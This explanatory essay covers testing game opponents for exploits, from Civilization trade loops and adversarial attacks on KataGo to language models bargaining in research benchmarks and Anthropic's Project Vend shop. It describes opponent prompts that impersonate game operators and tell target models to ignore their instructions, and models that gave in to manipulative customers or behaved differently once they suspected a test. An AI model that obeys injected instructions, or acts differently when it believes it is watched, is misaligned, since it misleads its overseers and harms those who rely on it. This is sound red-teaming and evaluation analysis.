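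A gap between the rival's buying and selling prices is a good defence against circular trades. In the earlier example, a player turned 80 gold into 10 favour, then 15 iron, then 90 gold. Cutting what the rival pays for iron by a little over 11 percent would remove the profit, and halving it would leave the player with 45 gold.

But the gap between buying and selling prices only works if the player has to buy the asset back. Suppose a town yields 1 gold per turn and a rival values it at 20 gold, as if the sale were permanent. With no gap, the rival buys and sells the town at 20. With a gap like *Old World*'s, the rival would sell the town for 20 but pay only 10. The table compares three ways for the seller to get the town back, counting the income they lose in the meantime.

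| How the town returns | Cost to the seller | Profit with no gap | Profit with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller buys it back at once | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| It flips, at 8.2 percent per turn | 7.8 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| The seller retakes it after one turn, in a war that costs 5 gold | 6 | 14 | 4 |

The gap makes the last two loops less profitable but doesn't close them. Both would close only if the rival paid 6 gold or less for the town, which is less than a third of its permanent value.

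A wide gap also blocks ordinary trade. If iron is worth 6 gold to the player and 10 to the rival, both would gain from a sale at 8. But a rival that pays only half the iron's value to it will offer 5, so the player won't sell. A discount based on the chance of return wouldn't affect a sale like this, because the iron isn't coming back.

### Charging for negotiation

Johnson blamed the rules of *Civilization III* for a trading problem that better prices would not have solved. He had given the game a bargaining table, a screen where human and computer players could combine gold, cities, technologies and treaties into any deal they liked. Whenever a computer rival learned a technology, it contacted everyone to see what it could get in return. This was the best strategy, because a seller keeps the technology and somebody else would probably sell it anyway, but it made the rivals look like a cartel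 to the human player.

In *Civilization IV*, Johnson made rivals refuse to trade technologies with players they disliked or with whoever was leading. The game also let players ask a rival to fill in either side of a deal, which saved them from adding 1 gold at a time until the rival accepted. The best strategy was still to contact every rival as often as possible and take whatever was on offer, which Johnson compares to using a vending machine.

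*Old World* has no bargaining table. To ask for peace or a trade deal, the player spends some of the nation's civic or military resources and sends an ambassador on a mission that takes several years. The ambassador may die on the way. A nation can have only one diplomatic mission at a time, and the outcome is an event that depends on the state of the game and on chance. Johnson wanted the delay partly so that players wouldn't use the undo button to take back a failed mission.

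This is a strong defence against any loop that depends on many small deals. A charge on its own is weaker. Buying five units of coal from Australia separately saved 373 gold and took four extra deals, so a fee would have to exceed 93 gold per deal to make splitting pointless. A player who wanted only one unit would then pay over 93 gold in fees for 19 gold's worth of coal. Correcting the price would be far better. The same fee would barely affect a player selling a town for a rival's whole treasury.

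Removing the table prevents players from designing their own deals. Johnson considered this risky because players had come to expect the table, but there were fewer complaints than expected. Removing it also creates a lot of work for writers, because the quality of diplomacy in *Old World* depends partly on how many events they have written.

### Which exploits need repairing?

Players disagree about whether some of these loops are exploits. The Hall of Fame needed a rule to compare its members' games, so Denniz banned "systematically making and breaking agreements for lump sums". Examples included repeatedly selling a resource, some gold per turn or a city, and ending each deal with a "phony war". Denniz didn't mind players breaking deals when they really meant to fight, but objected to them collecting 2,000 to 3,000 gold from several rivals in a short time. Denniz thought this was easier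 than any other strategy except adding gold with a debugging tool.

MadDjinn objected that Denniz was labelling normal options as exploits, and that the rules were not what the developers had intended. MadDjinn thought the list should be headed "game play styles disallowed", but did accept a few real exploits. In one, a player could build Oxford University, which gives its owner a free technology, then sell the city and build the university again somewhere else.

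DaveMcW suggested a test for a real war: a player who declares war to escape a loan may not make peace until they have captured the enemy's capital or half its cities. This discourages default by players who only want the money, but it does nothing to deter a player who was already planning a conquest. In a later discussion of Denniz's rules, a critic pointed out that anyone trying to win by conquest would be foolish not to empty each victim's treasury first, so the rule made the trick almost compulsory.

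Players also struggled to interpret "repeatedly" and "phony". One described borrowing 112 gold to buy a worker early in the game and noticing some turns later that the lender had left a worker unguarded. The player asked whether attacking to steal that worker would count as a phony war. A staff member replied that doing this once was fine, because the rule was meant to leave room for backstabbing. The critic answered that a complete ban would still let players backstab a rival and would only stop them from robbing it in the process. The critic's simpler version would have disqualified anyone who sold a city and then reconquered it, but would have let players retake cities they had given away. Another player liked the proposal but noticed that it would make some existing records unbeatable.

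In Johnson's distinction, as summarised in Kartones' *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, a "good" AI plays well, perhaps too well for the player to win, whereas a "fun" AI lets a skilled player win. This might seem to favour leaving exploits alone. In Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, Johnson places *Civilization* somewhere between the two. The games deliberately hold back their computer players. For example, rivals rarely punish a player for expanding too fast, because an early attack would be a bad experience.

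In Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Johnson says that patching exploits was a high priority because they tend to spoil a game's theme or are very unpleasant to carry out. A *Civilization III* player, who later programmed the AI for *Old World*, discovered that founding cities in evenly spaced rings around the capital minimised corruption, which drains a city's income. This became the dominant way to play until the developers patched it, though some players were sorry to lose the puzzle.

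An AI that is fun to play against can lose because it is cautious, forgiving or bad at war, without also buying the same town repeatedly. A developer can test whether a loop exists, but whether to remove it depends on what the game is for. A competition may reasonably ban exploits that a studio leaves in.

### A regression test for trades

A regression test checks, after every change to a program, that old faults have not come back. To test for trade loops, the developer can save the game just before each known loop begins and write a script that attempts the trades. The script should compare the player's total wealth before and after, because a rival that refuses one deal in the loop may still accept another version of that deal.

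| Replay | Vary | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a resource to one rival | The number of units in each deal | Splitting the sale doesn't bring in more |
| Buy a resource from one rival | The number of units in each deal | Splitting the purchase doesn't cost less |
| Sell a town and regain it | Founded or captured town, peace or trade deal, flip or war, same or different buyer next time | The player would have done at least as well by keeping the town |
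| Take payment in advance and break the deal | The turn on which it ends, and whether by war or pillage | The player would have done at least as well by keeping to the deal |
| Make ordinary trades | Game speed, era and difficulty | Rivals still accept them |

The script should try every size from 1 up to well past any limit in the code, because testing only one unit against ten can miss a mispriced quantity. In *Gathering storm*, jokii found that a rival in *Civilization VI* paid a lot for 2 oil and much less for any other number. A player in *I think something in the trade system is still a little bit bugged* could buy 2 iron for a flat 20 gold, while 10 iron cost 20 gold *per turn*. The script should also compare totals, so that small rounding errors add up to an amount the developer can see, and check that the goods are actually transferred. According to Valve's *Product Update* (2011),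 a hotfix for *Civilization V* closed an exploit that let players "sell" a free building every turn without losing it.

The developer should repeat deals within the same turn, on the next turn and after the first deal has expired. If a rule has a time limit, such as *Vox Populi*'s minimum age for a city, the script should try the turns on either side of it. If a loop depends on chance, such as a town flipping, it is safer to force the flip and measure the profit. With an 8.2 percent chance of a flip each turn, there is a 36 percent chance that the town still hasn't flipped after twelve turns, and the test would then pass without having checked the loop.

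The last row is the easiest to forget, and players' complaints are a good source of cases for it. Cases might include whether a rival on Marathon can buy the 60 iron it needs for a swordsman, whether two neighbours can swap badly placed cities, and whether a player who is 2 gold short can borrow the difference. A developer may accept some failures as a side effect of a repair, as *Vox Populi* did with the city swap. The test should still list them, so that whoever makes the next change can see which honest trades the game already refuses.

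## Testing opponents that learned to judge positions

Regression tests only catch known faults. A developer can find new ones in a scripted opponent by reading its pricing rule, but a learned opponent has no such rule. Its judgements come from the combined effect of millions of numbers in a neural network, so testers have to find its mistakes by playing against it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in the board game Go.

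### How self-play trains a value network

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download and run. Its creator, David Wu, explains how it learns in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026). A neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are worth considering and how likely each player is to win. The part that estimates the chance of winning is called the value network, and it does the same job as Shannon's formula f(P) in chess.

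Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches. It tries the moves that the network suggests, tries replies to them, and uses the network to score the positions that result.
2. It plays both sides of a whole game in this way.
3. It adjusts the network so that the suggested moves come closer to those the search preferred, and the estimated chance of winning comes closer to the actual result.
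4. It starts again with the adjusted network.

Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Search makes the program stronger than the network alone, so in each training round the network learns from moves better than its own.

Wu points out that a game gives feedback on many moves but has only one result, so the estimate of who is winning improves more slowly. For a tester, it matters more that the program learns only from positions that come up when it plays itself. If it wrongly treats some shape as safe, its opponent makes the same mistake and doesn't attack it. The error then doesn't affect the result, so training doesn't correct it.

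Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each version to beat the one before. It begins with rock, switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The program never improves, even though each version wins every game against its predecessor.

There were reasons to hope that Go would be different. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. It also cites an argument that circles of this kind become rarer in real games as the players get stronger, though the paper's own results count against that argument.

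### Best response and exploitability

A best response to a strategy is the strategy that does best against it. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with optimal play:

exploitability of s = max over b of u(b, s) − v.

Here u(b, s) is what an opponent using strategy b wins from s on average, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played optimally.

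A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The loser of each round gives the winner one point.

| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

An opponent who mixes the three gets an average of these gains, so no mix gains more than always playing paper. Optimal play, which chooses each option a third of the time, breaks even against everyone, so v is 0. The player's exploitability is therefore a quarter of a point per round.

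A high win rate is weak evidence of low exploitability, because it depends on the opponents a player happened to meet, while exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament where everybody else plays scissors, a player who always chooses rock will win every round. That player is still as exploitable as possible, because it would lose every round to an opponent who always chose paper.

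Nobody can calculate the best response to a Go program, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Instead, a tester can train an adversary and see how much it wins. The program is at least that exploitable, and a better adversary might show that it is more so. A failed attack proves much less, because the tester may have trained the adversary badly.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. The researchers used "gray-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed during the attack, and the adversaries could only make legal moves.

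The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program models its opponent as a copy of itself, which would have been inaccurate here.

The adversary started with a random network and would have lost nearly every game against the finished KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions from KataGo's training. They moved it to stronger versions as it began to win, and later let KataGo search more.

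A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It left a few stones scattered in territory that KataGo evaluated as its own. KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, and under the computer rules in use KataGo got no points for the territory containing the stray stones. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

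Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, much as a developer would patch a scripted opponent. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program, and the adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

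| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a very good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

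These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Two optimal players who take each colour equally often will each win half their games on average. An adversary that wins 97.3 percent is 47.3 percentage points above that, out of a possible 50.

Although the adversary beats KataGo, it is terrible at Go and loses to human amateurs whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of circular result because it showed that they had found a specific weakness. A program that had learned to play better Go than KataGo would have beaten the amateurs too.

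### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to surround one of the adversary's groups until KataGo's stones connect in a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

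Nobody is entirely sure why KataGo misjudges these rings. Wu thinks the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. One of these rules concerns "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. An eye is usually false, and so gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that both look false. This confuses beginners too, but Wu says people usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

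The rarity of rings in training probably made KataGo's errors worse. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo began playing a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions that already had rings, and within two months its estimates for many such positions had changed dramatically. The commenter inferred that rings had come up far less often than that in ordinary self-play, too rarely for the network to learn how they work.

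Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By comparison, the leading professional Shin Jinseo received two extra stones against KataGo in 2026 and won two games out of three, apparently without using this attack.

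The attack also works on other programs, though it transfers better when people carry it out. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Human players who understood the idea beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Even an exploit that seems too obscure for players to find can spread, because they may only need to watch somebody else's game.

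KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Players found trade loops in *Civilization* because a price looked odd, but nothing would have looked odd about KataGo's estimate for a ring, which was near certain and came from a program that was nearly always right.

### Defences against the attack

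In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to protect a Go program. They judged each defence mainly by training new adversaries against it. They wanted a program that made no losing blunders a human would avoid and that nobody could beat with few resources.

KataGo's developers adopted the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had. The retrained adversary still captured rings, though slightly different ones.

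A second adversary used a new trick called the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, in a position where KataGo would then have to capture one back. Most versions of the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position, and here that rule blocked the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids.

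For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the program to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. About 18 percent of the program's practice games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. By the end, the program could beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but it still lost to the last one and to another that had never played the intermediate versions.

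For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this made it hard to follow a large ring. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness.

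| Defence | Losses to attacks it had trained on, or to the original adversary | Losses to new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written positions | None | 91% to the gift attack at 512 visits; 56% to a ring attack at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% to one adversary at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096; 42% to another at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

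The defences gave some protection. After the arms race, one of the new adversaries almost never won when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. But attackers still needed far less computing than defenders. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games when the program searched 512 positions per move had used less than 5 percent as much computing as that program.

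Since convolutional networks have been ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. The researchers also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computing. During the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. If varied attacks could be found with less computing, a program might be able to train against enough of them.

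In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer doubted that it meant much which variant of the ring attack a particular adversary found. This is a sensible view for testers too, because adversaries that capture rings of different shapes have all found the same weakness. The gift attack exploits a separate one.

After every update to a learned opponent, the tester therefore has to replay old attacks and also train a new adversary against the updated program. In 2023, KataGo would have passed a test that only replayed old attacks. Ideally, the tester trains adversaries from more than one starting point, because Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by going back to an early version of their adversary. If that takes too much compute, there are less demanding searches. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied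 set of game situations in which a finished agent makes mistakes, without training anything.

### Where KataGo's weakness stands now

KataGo judges rings much better than it used to, but still not reliably. In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has been trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Whether a ring survives can depend on its size, the empty points around it, the eyes inside it and several other groups fighting nearby. There are too many combinations to cover by hand, so the network will still misjudge some unusual ones.

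A better network design may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers so that the network could recognize local shapes and connect distant ones. The original adversary played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. It succeeded in 70 percent of games against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one.

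This is a large difference, but the test was easy. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried had also done well against the original adversary. The two networks also learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so the result may not apply to a program trained like KataGo.

KataGo has since added official support for transformers in version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, and its developers planned to use them for self-play as well. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but that claim is about ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable too, so a tester should assume that the new networks have the weakness until a freshly trained adversary has failed to find it.

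### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Similar cases had appeared in video games a few years earlier. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 in December 2018. In a live match the next month, MaNa beat a newer version of it. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few units into AlphaStar's base, withdrew when AlphaStar turned its army around, and waited before returning. The army spent much of the game walking back and forth while MaNa built a larger one.

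Later in 2019, DeepMind published a version of AlphaStar trained in a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents had to play well against everyone. The "main exploiters" only had to beat the current main agents, so they could specialise in whatever those agents handled badly. The "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Old copies of all three stayed in the league, and the main agents kept playing against them. This discourages the rock-paper-scissors circle, since an agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy will soon face it again.

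A main exploiter does much the same job as the KataGo adversary, except that the program it beats then learns from the defeat. AlphaStar ended up ranked above 99.8 percent of human players, but that ranking reflects average performance, as KataGo's results do. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues may be more robust than plain self-play, though they take more computing. Tseng and colleagues' arms race was a small version of a league, with one adversary at a time, and nine rounds did not make KataGo robust.

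In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play the team game *Dota 2* against its system OpenAI Five for several days. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. An average over thousands of teams doesn't measure how well the system would do against a team that had found a plan that worked.

### Measuring losses against a near-perfect poker player

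Testing every program against a single opponent that plays almost perfectly might avoid the need to train adversaries. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) built such a test for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Their opponent, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium strategy. It beat Slumbot, winner of the last computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their opponents.

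Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands of poker each, and used a statistical method to remove most of the effect of luck from the results. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, lost 136, about twice as much as a program that folded every hand.

These scores measure only some of the mistakes a poker player can make. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

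- *Expected-value mistakes* are actions that an equilibrium player would never take and that lose money even against a perfect opponent.
- *Frequency mistakes* are actions that are reasonable in themselves, but that the player takes too often or too rarely.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it never exploits a frequency mistake. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Against an opponent who chooses each option a third of the time, a player who favours rock and a player who always chooses rock both break even. A benchmark of this kind would give both a perfect score, although the first player's exploitability is a quarter of a point per round and the second's is a full point.

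The gap is easy to calculate for a poker program that always folds. The two players take turns posting the big blind and a small blind half its size. An opponent who raises every hand wins the folder's small blind in one hand and its big blind in the next, an average of three-quarters of a big blind per hand, or 75 per 100 hands. No opponent can win more, so the folder's exploitability is 75. GTO Wizard AI won only 64.6 from it, presumably because it folded some weak hands it could safely have played.

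The gap could be much wider for a language model. Facing a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its best hands and called with almost all the rest. An attentive opponent would learn to fold whenever it raised again, and so lose less to its best hands. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, but did not measure this. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 is best read as a minimum. To find out how much more it could lose, someone would have to train an opponent against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

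### Misjudged positions and mispriced assets

None of these experiments involved trade. KataGo misjudges whether stones are safe, and AlphaStar overreacted to a small raid. Neither result shows that a learned opponent would pay as much for a town that will soon go back to its seller as for one it could keep permanently. The gift attack is the closest case, because KataGo gives something away when it can't legally take anything back. But its error was about the board position, not about how long a buyer would keep an asset.

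Self-play might teach an opponent to avoid the town sale. A value network learns from the results of whole games, so if sellers often took their towns back, buyers would lose more often and the network should learn to value such towns less. That only works if some seller tries the trick during training. Otherwise the sale, like the ring of stones, will be too rare for the network to learn about. A developer could check by freezing a learned opponent that trades and training an adversary against it that is able to sell a town and take it back.

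## Testing language models that bargain and trade

A language model can play a trading game without being trained on it, as long as a program describes the game in text and carries out the model's replies. The model has no pricing formula or value network. The price it will pay for a town depends on its prompt (the instructions and rules it receives at the start), the conversation so far, and associations it learned from text. It can therefore respond differently to the same offer when the wording changes.

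Language models give players a new way to exploit the AI, by arguing about what goods are worth. In *Civilization IV*, a player can change what is in a deal, but arguing won't change how `AI_dealVal` values iron. A language model reads the player's messages along with the rules, so a claim about the value of iron may change what the model pays for it.

### Overpaying despite a price list

In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had language models play a version of *Sidereal Confluence*, a board game about trade between species. Each species has converters that turn some resources into others but doesn't produce enough of the right resources to run them all, so everyone can gain from trade.

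In each turn, the players first negotiate in ordinary language and make binding trades, then run their converters. Finally, they use a resource called Ships to bid secretly for colonies and technologies that will be useful in later turns. Winners give up all the Ships they bid. A player's score is the total value of what it holds at the end of the game.

In the first set of games, the same model controlled every species. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. GLM-4.7 also did badly, although it is newer than GPT-5. The strongest models stayed competitive in 20 more games that mixed different models, but that is a small sample for ranking them. All of these models are now well behind the best current models.

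The models usually made legal moves, but some of their trades were poor. The game gave them a table of values in which a Ship was worth about 1. Feng and colleagues picked out these examples from the records:

| Model | Deal | Listed value of the price for one Ship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Bought a Ship for 3 Industry | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Bought a Ship from DeepSeek-V3.2 for 2 Culture | 2 |
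| Claude Opus 4 | Offered 2 Food for a Ship | 2 |
| Qwen-Plus | Asked for 4 Culture and 1 Biotech in return for a Ship | 5.5 |

GPT-4o-mini described its purchase as highly favourable. Qwen-Plus's demand could have been a tough opening offer, except that the model wrote that it had passed a fairness check. Feng and colleagues also count DeepSeek's sale as a seller's mistake, but according to the table, DeepSeek received twice what it gave up.

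Feng and colleagues say that these examples illustrate a type of mistake and don't show how common it is. They accept that a Ship can be worth more than 1 to a player who needs it to win an auction, but suspect that the models confuse a Ship's importance in auctions with its price in ordinary trade, or rely on what the word "ship" suggests. A tester could check the second explanation by renaming Ships "tokens" without changing the rules. If the name is the cause, the price should fall.

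The models also bargained passively. In one game, a model held a scarce Hypertech token that several others wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable, without asking what the other buyers would offer.

### An opponent selected for profit

The attack on KataGo kept one player fixed and trained another solely to beat it. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, applied the same idea to bargaining. They used four games, each lasting at most ten turns:

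- *Splitting*: two players divide 100, and each has costs of 30. If they don't agree, both get zero.
- *Trade*: a seller with costs of 40 negotiates with a buyer to whom the item is worth 80.
- *Shared project*: two players can fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If they commit less than 100 in total, they get their money back.
- *Auction*: two players make secret bids for an item worth 30 to each. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

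The opponent was always GPT-5.2, which the researchers improved by searching for a better prompt, without changing the model. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variations of every prompt it had kept, played several games with each variation against the target model, and kept the four with the highest average profit. Profit was the only feedback the search used. Nobody told the opponent what an attack should look like or judged its messages.

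The researchers then had the opponent play 20 games against each target with its original prompt and 20 with the best prompt from the search. The table shows the opponent's average profit before and after the search for two of the six targets.

| Game | Against GPT-OSS-120B | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 20.5 → 65.0 | 20.3 → 39.1 |
| Trade | 29.1 → 60.3 | 17.9 → 36.8 |
| Shared project | 14.5 → 70.0 | 16.5 → 31.3 |
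| Auction | 12.2 → 29.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 |

In the first three games, the two players can gain at most 40 between them. If the opponent averages more than 40, the target must be losing money, though it could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 5 out of 100 in every splitting game, which left it 25 short of its costs. In the shared project game, it paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

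GPT-5.2 seems to have done better, but its average loss of 13.1 in the splitting game understates what it lost when it made a deal. The opponent made 39.1 on average, so the two results add up to 26 instead of 40. This fits a deal in 13 of the 20 games and no deal in the other seven. In those 13 games, GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20 on average, which a tester would miss by looking only at the opponent's average profit.

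Some of the successful messages were ordinary haggling, with a low opening offer, a false deadline or a supposedly cheaper supplier. Others pretended to come from the people running the game, invented limits on what the target could bid, or claimed that the screen showed the two players' shares the wrong way round. Wang, Politi and colleagues say the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics, but several of the messages they print tell the target to ignore its instructions, which is hard to call negotiation. Separating the game's rules from the player's messages may protect the target from impersonation but not from skilled haggling.

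As a defence, the researchers had each target write a short list of lessons from the records of its worst games, then added the list to the start of its prompt. Against the same opponent, all six targets stopped losing money in the splitting game and made profits ranging from 1.6 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.3 for GPT-5.2. An even split would have given each of them 20, so they still did not get much of the surplus.

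The test used the opponent that had produced the lessons, so it resembles replaying an old attack. Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most of the defended targets also resisted newly optimised opponents, but give no figures. KataGo's first defence completely stopped the original adversary but lost to new ones, so a developer should repeat the search after adding the lessons.

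For the first three games, a simpler safeguard could also work: ordinary code could calculate the target's profit from each deal and block any deal that leaves the target worse off than refusing. Messages could not change the result of this check. However, the check would not make the model a better bargainer, and the code would need the value of each item. For a town that may return to its seller, the developer would still have to solve the original pricing problem.

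### A shop with mischievous customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in 2025, the company and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees and enjoyed tricking it.

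Customers persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, and others then used those discounts to argue down their own prices. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When tungsten cubes became popular, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

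One employee asked why staff got a 25 percent discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Its decision was only part of a long conversation, unlike a correction to a formula, which stays in place until someone changes it. Claudius kept notes because it couldn't process the shop's whole history at once, so it may have lost track of the decision. Anthropic also suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests.

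Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in a second phase, after the company introduced newer models and better tools, including an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic made many changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. It thinks one of the most important was requiring Claudius to research costs and delivery times before giving a quote. But the employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which made the shop easier to run.

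Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another's trades could have the same problem, much as KataGo's self-play left it with a blind spot.

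The employees also found new tricks. One proposed a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The two agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of one supplier's estimated range, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

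Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. These trials show that determined customers can find weaknesses, but they don't give a failure rate that a developer could compare between models.

### A year of running a vending machine

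Andon Labs has a simulated version of the shop that does allow comparisons. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original test, in which even models that usually made a profit failed in some runs. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. Some suppliers overcharge or change their terms after making an attractive offer. Others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year.

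Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table compares that estimate with the average results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September:

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
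| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The balance alone doesn't show what mistakes a model made. A model that relied on a dishonest supplier could finish with the same balance as one that failed to restock the machine.

Too much suspicion can also cost a model money. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that in November Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model remembered the benchmark's paper and suspected it was taking a test. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real players, so developers should test trades in the actual game.

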